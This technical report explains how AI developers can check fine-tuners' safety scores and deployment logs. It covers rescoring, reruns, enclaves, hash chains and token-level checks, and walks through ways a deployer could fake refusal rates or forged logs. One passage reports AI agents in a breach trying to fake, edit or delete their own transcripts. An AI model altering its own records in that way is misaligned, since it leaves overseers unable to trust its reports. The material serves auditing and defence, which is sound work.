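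Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four models for five rounds each. Safety generally fell in the first two rounds and then improved, and the two larger models ended about as safe as they started. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, describes the changes in safety as unpredictable.

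Training a model to behave harmfully on one subject can make it behave harmfully on others. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to write insecure code. When a fine-tuner has downloaded the weights, the developer therefore depends on the fine-tuner's own tests of the tuned model.

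### What a checkable result contains

"97% refusals" gives the developer almost nothing to check. A checkable result also contains:

- the exact model, identified by a hash of its weights, with any system prompt and filters around it
- the sampling settings, the limit on answer length and the software that ran the model
- the name and version of the test, including the language of the prompts
- every prompt with its answer (the item-level outputs), including answers that were empty or cut off
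- the scoring method, with the exact version of any AI grader
- the number of runs, and which of them the reported figure comes from.

The number of runs matters because the same procedure can give different scores, and a company that doesn't have to disclose how many runs it made can send only the best one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) plots the range of harmfulness scores among five models trained in the same way. It also measures how far a single model's scores moved across five tests with randomness on.

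Few published results meet this standard. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected results in 31 reporting formats. All the records named the model, but on average across the formats, only 23% gave the temperature (the main setting for randomness) and 27% named the platform that ran the model. Details like these can change scores substantially. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers used different evaluation software.

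### Shared formats and verified results

In Every Eval Ever, Batzner and colleagues propose a shared format of the same name. Each record covers one evaluation run and has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the score means. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default. An optional companion file holds the prompts and answers. Free converters produce these records from the output of three common evaluation programs, so a small company that uses one of those programs has little extra work.

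By May 2026 the project's public database held more than 200,000 results. Software checks that each new record has the required fields and data types, but not that the score is true. If two records conflict, the database keeps both.

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026. It lets anyone submit a score for a model on the Hugging Face site, and the score appears on the model's page and on a leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a submission needs only the dataset, the task and the score. A link to logs is optional. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the site keeps submissions under version control, which records later changes.

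Some scores on Hugging Face carry a "verified" badge, which means the test ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect AI, a free evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute. The badge is useful evidence that someone ran the test, but it doesn't show that customers use the model that was tested.

A tool described in the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* now connects the two schemes. It copies scores from the database to the model pages, links back to the full record, and flags any score that differs from one already there. The coalition also puts a checkmark beside results that come from an organisation's own account. Readers could easily mistake this mark of authenticity for a sign of accuracy. Model owners can hide results on their own pages.

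So far the tool handles four tests (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K), which measure knowledge or reasoning rather than refusals. The pharmacy company may also have good reason not to publish 500 harmful prompts and its assistant's answers. It could still use the format and send the record and companion file only to the developer.

### Five checks, from cheapest to dearest

With such a record, the developer can choose among five checks. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a small model and a test of 500 prompts.

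| Check | What the sender supplies | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and plausibility | Counts and settings | Impossible figures, missing answers | A careful invention | Minutes |
| Rescoring the stored outputs | Every prompt and answer | Faulty or generous scoring | Edited or invented answers | A few dollars, plus some hours of reading |
| Rerunning a random subset | The weights or a test copy | Invented results, a wrong setup | Small overstatements, training on the test | Cents of computing, plus hours or days of staff time |
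| Attested hardware | The weights, in encrypted form | A swapped model, test or score | A poor test | Under $10 of computing, but weeks of engineering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof, and a commitment to the weights | A swapped model or altered answers | A poor test | Prohibitive for large models |

### Arithmetic and plausibility

A developer can check whether a reported refusal rate is possible given the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, each one is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the rate can be 97.0% (485 refusals) but not 97.3%, unless the company averaged several runs or left some prompts out.

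Missing answers are a more common problem. Suppose 100 of the 500 requests timed out and the assistant refused 388 of the other 400. The company could honestly report a 97% refusal rate. But the rate over all 500 requests could be anywhere from 77.6%, if the assistant would have complied with all the missing ones, to 97.6%.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports comparatively low rates of unsafe answers for a small model called VibeThinker-3B, 18.3% and 14.5% on two tests. However, the results include its answers to only 63.8% and 82.1% of the prompts, against at least 94% for every other model in that comparison, and the paper warns that a missing answer isn't a refusal.

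The developer can also ask whether the figure is likely. A 97% refusal rate would be unusually high after customer-support training, though the company may have added refusal examples to its training data. The developer can also ask why five runs all gave exactly 485 refusals, though an honest company would get identical counts if it turned randomness off. These checks can only raise questions, because carefully fabricated results will pass them all.

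### Rescoring the stored outputs

If the company sends all 500 answers, the developer can score them again with its own grader. This catches scoring mistakes and doubtful cases that the company decided in its own favour.

As with jailbreak tests, the result depends heavily on the scorer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares two ways of scoring 91,090 stored answers to harmful requests. One looked for explicit refusals, and the other used Llama Guard, an AI model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. They disagreed on about a tenth of the answers (the paper prints the number as "9.653", presumably 9,653). In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no explicit refusal but Llama Guard rated it safe. If such answers made up the same share of the pharmacy company's 500, about 49 would be rated safe without being explicit refusals. By counting them as refusals,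 the company could raise its refusal rate from about 87% to 97% without making up any answers.

The developer's own grader may be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and some of the models then answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, which made broken models look dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that conclusions about a fine-tune's safety could depend on the test and the scorer even when the answers were coherent. When two scorers disagree, a person should read the disputed answers, which might take an afternoon for 50 long ones.

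Refusal counts also don't measure how bad the remaining answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, which refused fairly often, sometimes produced threats and insults that never appeared in its tests of the original. The developer should therefore look first at the 15 answers that the company counted as failures.

Rescoring does not check whether the answers are genuine. If an employee edited them, or ran the test on the base model and mislabelled the file, another grader will get the same false result.

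### Rerunning a random subset

To find out whether the answers are real, the developer has to run the model. Suppose the company lends it a test copy of the assistant. The developer draws 60 of the 500 prompts at random, runs them and counts 51 refusals, or 85%. It draws the prompts only after receiving the stored outputs, so that the company can't prepare for them.

If the true refusal rate is 97%, the developer should see 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 failures on average. It saw nine. The chance of exactly k failures is

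P(k) = C(60, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 60. For nine failures this gives 0.000062. Adding the chances of ten, eleven and so on brings the total to 0.000073, or about one in 13,700.

This calculation treats the 97% as exact, although the company's run also involved some luck. To allow for that, the developer can combine the company's 15 failures in 500 tries with its own nine in 60, for a total of 24 in 560. If both runs had the same underlying failure rate, the chance that nine or more of the 24 failures would occur in the developer's 60 tries is about one in 2,700. That is less extreme, but luck is still a poor explanation for the difference.

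Dishonesty is only one of the others, and as with misuse reports, the developer should rule out innocent causes first.

| Innocent cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The developer left out the system prompt, or marked the turns of the conversation differently | Repeat the run with the company's exact input |
| The two runs used different sampling settings | Repeat the run with the recorded settings |
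| One side ran a compressed copy of the model, or different software | Use the company's files and software version |
| The prompts differ | Compare the hashes of the two prompt files |
| The graders differ | Score both sets of answers with one grader |
| The test copy is newer than the model in the report | Compare the hashes of the weights |

Batzner and colleagues found several such causes when they reran three models on 14 public tests from HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, and compared individual scores. On one test, they couldn't compare scores because some data rows had changed order, so the same recipe selected different examples. On another, the official file contained empty answers from one model, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. On a third, the scores agreed for about 92% of the items, which fits ordinary random variation. Some smaller differences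 remained unexplained.

The company's item-level outputs can help the developer find out why the results differ. Suppose they show refusals for eight of the nine prompts that failed in the rerun. The developer can run each of the eight another 20 times. If the assistant complies nearly every time, chance can't explain the recorded refusals, so either the company used a different setup or its record is wrong.

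Perhaps the developer had left out the system prompt. It adds the prompt, draws 60 new items and gets 57 refusals. If the true rate is 97%, there is a 27% chance of three or more failures, so this result fits the report. It also fits true rates between about 86% and 98%. The developer has confirmed that the assistant refuses most of these requests, but not the exact figure.

A rerun this small will usually expose an invented score but often miss an exaggerated one. If the developer treats six or more failures as suspicious, it will wrongly suspect a company that truthfully reports 97% about once in 110 reruns. But it will miss a company that reports 97% when its true rate is 94% in 85% of reruns. The company may also have trained its model on the test prompts, in which case even a full rerun will reproduce the score. The developer can check for this by adding similar prompts that the company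 has never seen.

### Running the test in attested hardware

The company may not want to hand over its weights, and the developer may not want to reveal its unseen prompts. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets them run a test together while keeping both private. An enclave is a protected area of a computer where the hardware encrypts the memory and keeps out other software, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside.

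When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match software that the recipient trusts, and the statement must contain a fresh number that the recipient chose, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

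Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version of this for AI safety tests. With the pharmacy company as the owner of the model and the developer as the auditor, it would work as follows:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, a separate enclave compresses it and issues an attestation that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy.
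2. The test enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. It generates a pair of encryption keys and issues an attestation for the public one.
3. Both parties check the attestation. The company then uses the key to encrypt its weights, and the developer uses it to encrypt its test code and prompts. Each sends its files to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the test code can't interfere with the rest.
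5. It publishes the total score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the prompts.
6. Later, a customer can use the model in another enclave. That enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log, and each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and 500 prompts for each of three tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio between its prices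 for the ordinary processor and the graphics processor.

The enclave was also slow, generating 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on the graphics processor. At those speeds, 500 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 23 hours and cost about $8.70 in the enclave, compared with 12 minutes and 18 cents on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't measured it.

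Compression also changed the model being tested. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions on a knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the graphics processor, though the two setups also differed in other ways. The share of toxic answers was similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A fine-tuner that tests a compressed copy and deploys the full model has therefore tested a slightly different model from the one it deploys, even though the attestation links the two.

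An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. It also doesn't show that the test was any good. Bicakci makes the same point about grant decisions, where an attestation shows which model and rules someone used but not whether the decision was fair. The protocol publishes only a total score, so the developer can't rescore the answers unless the test code outputs them too.

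A company of twelve people can afford $8.70, but it doesn't have enough staff for the engineering. Schnabl and colleagues mention poor documentation, a lack of easy-to-use software and tight memory limits. If the pharmacy company will lend its weights under a confidentiality agreement, an ordinary rerun of the evaluation gives the developer most of the same assurance for much less work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

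A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a particular result, and others can check the proof without seeing the computation's secret inputs.

The company would first publish a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then express the model's calculations as a very large system of equations and generate a proof that the committed weights produced these 500 answers from these 500 prompts. The developer could check the proof without running the model. The developer would also have to supply the starting number for any random choices, because otherwise the company could try many numbers and keep the one that gave the most refusals.

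Bicakci calls the computation needed to produce the proof prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and sees the method as a medium- to long-term alternative to enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower, though neither paper measures how much computation they take. Even a perfect proof would not show that the test was suitable or that customers use the committed model. A developer that needs to check results this year can leave this method out of its plans.

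### Is the tested model the deployed one?

The 97% may be correct for the model the company tested but not for the one it deployed. The company may have retrained its assistant since the test, or tested a cautious version and deployed a more obliging one.

If the company records a hash of the weights with each test and each new release, anyone with access to both files can check in minutes whether they match. Many fine-tuners train a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leave the base weights unchanged, so the company should hash both. The hashes are much stronger evidence if the firm that hosts the model, or an enclave, computes them than if the company reports them itself. A mismatch can be harmless, because saving the same model in another number format changes the hash.

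A developer without access to the deployed weights can compare the live assistant's outputs with those of the tested copy. Two copies of the same model can answer a prompt differently, but any given answer is equally likely from either copy. Suppose the tested copy starts its reply to a certain prompt with "Sorry" in 70 of 100 tries and the live assistant does so in 50 of 100. If the models were the same, a gap at least this large would appear about 0.4% of the time. With 50 prompts, however, there is an 18% chance of at least one such gap by luck alone. The developer should therefore add up the gaps over all the prompts, then shuffle the labels that show which answers came from which copy and recalculate the total, repeating this 999 times. If the models were the same, the chance of the real total being larger than all 999 shuffled totals would be one in 1,000.

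Such a difference in behaviour may come from a filter or a new system prompt rather than a change to the model. Finding no difference is also weak evidence, because two versions may behave alike on ordinary prompts and differ only on rare ones. A dishonest company could also recognise the test questions and send them to its safer version, so it helps to submit them from an ordinary customer account, mixed with everyday requests.

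Sometimes the developer needs to check whether a model descends from its own. A misuse report may name the developer's model when the company involved built on a competitor's. If the developer can get the weights, it can compare them with its own, because fine-tuning usually changes the base weights only slightly, while models trained separately start from different random numbers.

A statistical test can make this precise. The developer pairs each unit in a layer of its model with the unit in the same position in the other model, and measures how similar their weights are. It then repeats the measurement with 999 random pairings. If the models are unrelated, the chance that the original pairing beats all the random ones is again one in 1,000. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its units without changing its behaviour, so the developer may first have to search for the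 best match between units.

With access only to a model's outputs, a developer can test whether the model was built from the developer's base model by looking for a fingerprint. For example, the developer could train the base model before release to give a fixed reply to an odd question. Further training may erase the fingerprint, so its absence proves little. Finding the fingerprint doesn't show that the model is safe either, since the model that lost 64.5 points in the *SafeTune* experiments was built from its base model too.

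### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, an outside rerun publicly failed to reproduce a fine-tuner's test results. Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B on 5 September. He described it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the best open-weight model in the world, and published test scores that rivalled those of leading closed models. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, not safety.

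Anyone could download the weights, and within days outsiders were rerunning the tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that the model scored lower on a knowledge test than the original Llama 3.1 70B. Some users compared the weights with Meta's and reported that they were closer to the older Llama 3 than to Llama 3.1. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and published new files.

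He also gave some testers access to a version running on a private server. That version did better, but the testers couldn't tell whether it was the model he had published. Some users argued from its answers that it was another company's model. Sahil Chaudhary, who ran the server and whose company, Glaive, had supplied the training data, later denied this.

Shumer apologised on 10 September. In October, Chaudhary published an account of the episode and material for repeating the tests. His new scores were close to most of the original ones but lower on two mathematics tests. He blamed the difference on a bug in the scoring code. If the original announcement had included the stored answers, outsiders could have found such a bug by rescoring them. A hash of the tested weights would have let outsiders check on the first day whether the upload contained the wrong files.

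## Checking that deployment logs are genuine

The pharmacy company's September log holds 40,000 conversations, and the developer receives it in December. In those three months, an employee could have deleted the forged letter, replaced it with a refusal, or added conversations that never took place. A chain of hashes can expose such changes if the company started the chain when it recorded the entries. The developer has to run the model again to find out whether it could have produced the logged outputs.

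### What a log entry should contain

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that every log entry share the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each entry also has a field for details, two hashes and an optional signature. They treat each change to the prompt template, sampling settings, document search or safety filter as a separate event. If the pharmacy company rewrote its system prompt on 10 September and didn't log the change, the developer could unknowingly rerun the conversation of 14 September with the old prompt.

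To protect privacy, their free software stores hashes of each request and reply, with at most a short preview of the text. The hashes reveal a change to a text that the company keeps elsewhere, but nobody can rerun a conversation from them. For a rerun, the company has to record the hash of the weights, the sampling settings and the software version, as it would for an evaluation result. It also has to keep:

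- the full input as the model received it, with the system prompt, the earlier messages and the markers between turns
- every token the model generated, including any hidden reasoning
- the random seed, the starting number from which the software derives its random choices
- each tool call, with its exact parameters and result.

Logs of agents need to record still more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each action eight fields: what the model proposed, which safety rules checked it, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed as a result, which sources the agent had read, which code was running, and which other agent had delegated the task. If a travel-booking agent proposes a €50 refund but the software pays out €500, an investigator can compare the fields for the proposal and the action and see that the model wasn't at fault. The log leaves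 out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and contractual reasons, so it is less suitable for reruns.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one relevant safety-rule check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, including the right one, while a search by field returned only the right one.

The law requires much less than this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) quotes, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". It doesn't require cryptographic protection for the record, and it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy company.

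### A hash chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256 and put the word GENESIS in place of the previous hash for the first entry.

SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy rule with the same structure. A number stands for the content of each entry. To get an entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number, square the result and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, we use 000 as the previous hash.

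| Entry | Content | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about opening hours | 412 | (7 × 0 + 412)² = 169,744 | 744 |
| 2 | The forged letter | 385 | (7 × 744 + 385)² = 31,281,649 | 649 |
| 3 | A question about delivery | 290 | (7 × 649 + 290)² = 23,357,889 | 889 |

Now an employee replaces the letter in entry 2 with a refusal, which changes its number from 385 to 517. The developer recalculates the chain from the top. Entry 1 still gives 744. Entry 2 gives (7 × 744 + 517)² = 32,775,625, so its hash should be 625. The log has 649, so the check fails at entry 2.

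The employee could also correct the stored hash of entry 2 to 625. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 now fails, because (7 × 625 + 290)² = 21,762,225, whose last three digits are 225, and the log has 889.

A hash check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the log. Two programs may write the same entry with its fields in a different order, which changes the hash but not the meaning. To prevent this, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes converting every entry to one fixed form before hashing, with rules for field order, character encoding, timestamps and attachments.

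### Depositing the latest hash elsewhere

The employee can then store 225 as the hash of entry 3, and all three entries will pass. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anyone who controls the whole chain can rebuild it from the altered entry onwards. With SHA-256, this takes seconds. The company's signature doesn't help if the person rebuilding the chain can use the company's key.

But suppose the company had given the latest hash, 889, to somebody else on the evening of 14 September. The rebuilt chain ends in 225, so that person could tell that the log had been changed. To avoid detection, the employee would have to find a false history that also ends in 889. That is easy with a thousand possible hashes but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible with SHA-256.

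The developer can be that outside party, keeping a 64-character line that the company sends it every night. A neutral third party is useful when the two may later dispute what the company sent, or when a regulator has to believe one of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare a timestamping service, a public log and a public blockchain. They consider the blockchain worth using only where the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust.

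They also tested what depositing hashes adds to a hash chain by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last event, because no later entry contained its hash. It caught none of the ten forks, where a log splits into two internally consistent versions. A company might send one version to the developer and the other to its insurer. Comparing the versions with the deposited hashes exposed all ten.

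As with a single hashed file, changes made before the deposit go unnoticed. Brömme points out that the deposit proves a record existed in this form by a certain time, but not that the software captured what happened. The next section covers events that the company never recorded.

AI agents, as well as people, might alter a log. Brömme cites the independent investigation of July's Hugging Face breach, which documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts. A company that runs agents should therefore deposit its hashes somewhere the agents don't have write access.

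### Checking one entry without the whole log

With a simple chain, the developer can link an entry to the deposited hash only if it also has every later entry. A Merkle tree removes this requirement. The company hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left. It deposits this final hash, called the root.

In a log of eight entries, let H₃ be the hash of entry 3 and H₁₂ the hash of H₁ and H₂ together. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes H₄, H₁₂ and H₅₆₇₈. The developer hashes the entry to get H₃, hashes that with H₄ to get H₃₄, hashes that with H₁₂ to get H₁₂₃₄, and hashes that with H₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the deposited root, the entry was in the log when the company made the deposit. For a log of 40,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

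A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to its log. Suppose Monday's root covered entries 1 to 4 and Tuesday's root covers entries 1 to 8. The company sends H₅₆₇₈, and the developer hashes Monday's root together with it. If the result is Tuesday's root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log lengths can need a few more hashes.

Web security has long used both proofs. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses them for billions of certificates. The paper also cites a log of 80 million events that needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

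The main benefit to the developer is being able to draw a sample. After the company deposits the root on 1 October, the developer picks 200 entries at random, and the company sends them with their proofs. The company can't replace an awkward conversation with a more acceptable one after learning which entries the developer wants. It keeps the other 39,800 entries to itself.

### What tamper-evident logging costs

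The logging takes little computing time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of their events were synthetic, though a replay of 38 real ones from coding agents showed the same pattern. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports under 15 microseconds for adding an entry to a chain and about 102 for signing it, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

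If each of the pharmacy company's conversations produces ten events, a month's log would contain 400,000 events and require 205 megabytes of storage and about 19 seconds of computing. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about $9 a month on a cheap blockchain of the kind they tested and about $27,500 a month on the main Ethereum network. Sending the developer one root each night would cost practically nothing. These figures exclude the staff time needed to set up the software, which is probably the larger expense for a company of twelve people.

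Checking integrity also takes far less time than repeating the work. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) attaches a 1,876-byte record to each agent run. Checking that record took 0.47 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent took 16.88 seconds, about 36,000 times as long.

A hosting firm could also sign records. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) tests a way to check bills using a signed receipt for each call to a hosted model. Hashing and signing a receipt took under a millisecond, while a zero-knowledge proof that the charge was correct took about 148 milliseconds. If the hosting firm signed such receipts for a deployer's calls, the developer would have a record that the deployer couldn't rewrite without the firm's help.

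### Rerunning a logged prompt

A log that has not been altered may still have been fabricated from the start. The developer has an unusual advantage in detecting this because it holds the base model. It can rerun a logged prompt and check whether that model could have produced the logged output.

Comparing the two texts word for word doesn't work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can change slightly with the order of addition, which depends on the graphics processor and how busy it is. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge.

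The developer can avoid this divergence by feeding the logged prompt and output into the model together, instead of generating a new text. It then reads off which token is most likely under the model at each position, given the preceding logged text. This is also faster than generating, since the model processes all the positions at once.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a test called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". A language model gives every possible next token a score. Common software then adds random noise to each score, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it. The test has five steps:

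1. The sender generates its output with a known seed and logs the seed, the settings and all the tokens.
2. The developer runs the logged text through a trusted copy of the model and gets the scores at each position.
3. It recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores and finds the token that it would have picked.
4. It subtracts the total for the logged token from the total for its own pick. If they are the same token, the difference is zero.
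5. It caps very large differences, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs it knows to be honest.

Suppose the model scores the first word of its reply at 2.0 for "Dear", 1.6 for "Sorry" and 0.5 for "To". The temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9. Adding the noise to the scores gives totals of 2.7, 1.7 and 1.4, so the model picks "Dear". If the log has "Dear", the difference between the highest total and the logged word's total is zero. If someone has replaced the letter with a refusal that starts with "Sorry", the difference is 1.0.

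Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 2,000 prompts, changing one thing at a time. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the check exactly. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

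| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Compressed working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The poor results for detecting temperature faults come partly from pooling honest runs on different hardware. When the developer's hardware and software matched the sender's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even these faults.

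Of the cases in these experiments, the wrong seed most resembles an invented log, because the recorded seed would not produce the logged text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference was 0.51 for a wrong seed and rounded to zero for honest runs. This suggests that the test would expose a wholly invented answer of 100 tokens or more. Averaging over many tokens could still hide a short edit. Replacing 30 tokens in 10,000, at 0.51 each, would raise the average by only 0.0015, so a developer looking for doctored answers should score each answer separately. Even then, answers of 30 tokens would produce many false alarms in a log of 40,000.

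A more careful company could defeat the test by using the real model to produce the forged entry. After seeing that its assistant wrote the letter, it could rerun the prompt with new seeds until it gets a refusal, then log the refusal with its seed. The developer's check would find a difference of about zero, because the model did produce that text, though no user received it. Requiring the company to make its deposits promptly leaves it less time to do this. The developer could also prevent the company from choosing seeds by setting them with a rule, such as deriving each one from the request number and a value the developer sends the company each month.

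### TOPLOC's fingerprints

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records part of the model's internal calculation along with the text. It samples the numbers in the model's last layer, called activations, once every 32 tokens. It keeps the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least, and stores them as a polynomial of 258 bytes. Someone with the model can then rerun the text in one pass and compare the new values with the stored ones. For the pharmacy company's 40,000 answers a month, at 500 tokens each, this would add about 160 megabytes.

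The comparison counts how many of the 128 values differ in rough size and rejects the text if more than 38 do. Honest runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 mismatches. When Ong and colleagues checked a text against a different model, at least 125 values differed. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that a slight fine-tune or a small prompt change is much harder to detect.

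Checking fingerprints can be more sensitive than checking tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' own version detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens and, unlike Token-DiFR, doesn't need the seed. But they also identify a weakness that matters more for logs than for the hosting services these methods were built for. A sender can write any text, run it through the right model and store the resulting activations. The fingerprint will be perfect, but it only shows that someone ran the text through the model, not whether the model wrote it. For example, a pharmacy employee could type a refusal by hand and produce a perfect fingerprint for it.

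### IMMACULATE's audit of selected queries

Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a provider that keeps its model secret. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. For every request, it stores the model's scores and sends the user a commitment to them. An auditor sends requests that look ordinary, then reveals itself and demands that the provider prove, for those requests, how far the stored scores are from those the committed model would give with the same tokens chosen at each step.

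Large gaps were rare in honest runs. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap exceeded the threshold at 0.017% of steps in ordinary use, at 1.7% when the provider used lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic, and at 11% when it substituted a much smaller model. A single request was enough to detect the substitution 42% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and the test, but was enough to detect the 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time.

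Low rates like these can be enough if the cheating is common. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects 1% of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and the number needed for a 95% chance is

N = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

An honest provider lost at most 1% of its speed. The proofs, which Guo and colleagues ran in an enclave, took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary use of the model, but the provider needs them only for audited requests.

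Random sampling works well against a provider that cheats on every tenth request to save money, but a deployer with something to hide may alter only five conversations out of 40,000. Even if the check never missed an altered entry, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one of the five only 32% of the time. A developer that holds the right weights may do better to check every conversation. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating tokens at a few dollars per million. At $3 per million, the 20 million output tokens in the pharmacy company's month would cost $60, plus the cost of processing the prompts.

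Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the enclave, but can take a long time to generate. Ong and colleagues calculate from one system's published speeds that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a faster method that proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, and reports a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model that took 46 seconds to check. But any given false piece had only a 3 in 161 chance of being selected. The proof was also for a modified version of the model, which agreed with the ordinary one on the most likely next token about 85% of the time.

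### From hosting providers to deployers' logs

Karvonen et al., Ong et al. and Guo et al. all studied companies that run a named model for customers. In their tests, the checker or the prover had the right weights, and the researchers knew the exact input. The faults they tested were compression, substituted models, wrong settings and altered prompts. None of the papers tested a deployer's log that someone had edited months after it was recorded.

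Four things are often missing from such a log.

| What is missing | Effect on the check | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Many different outputs would fit | Measure how likely the model finds the text, which can take 5 to 10 times as many tokens and is easier to fool |
| The system prompt | An honest output looks wrong | Get the exact input and repeat the check |
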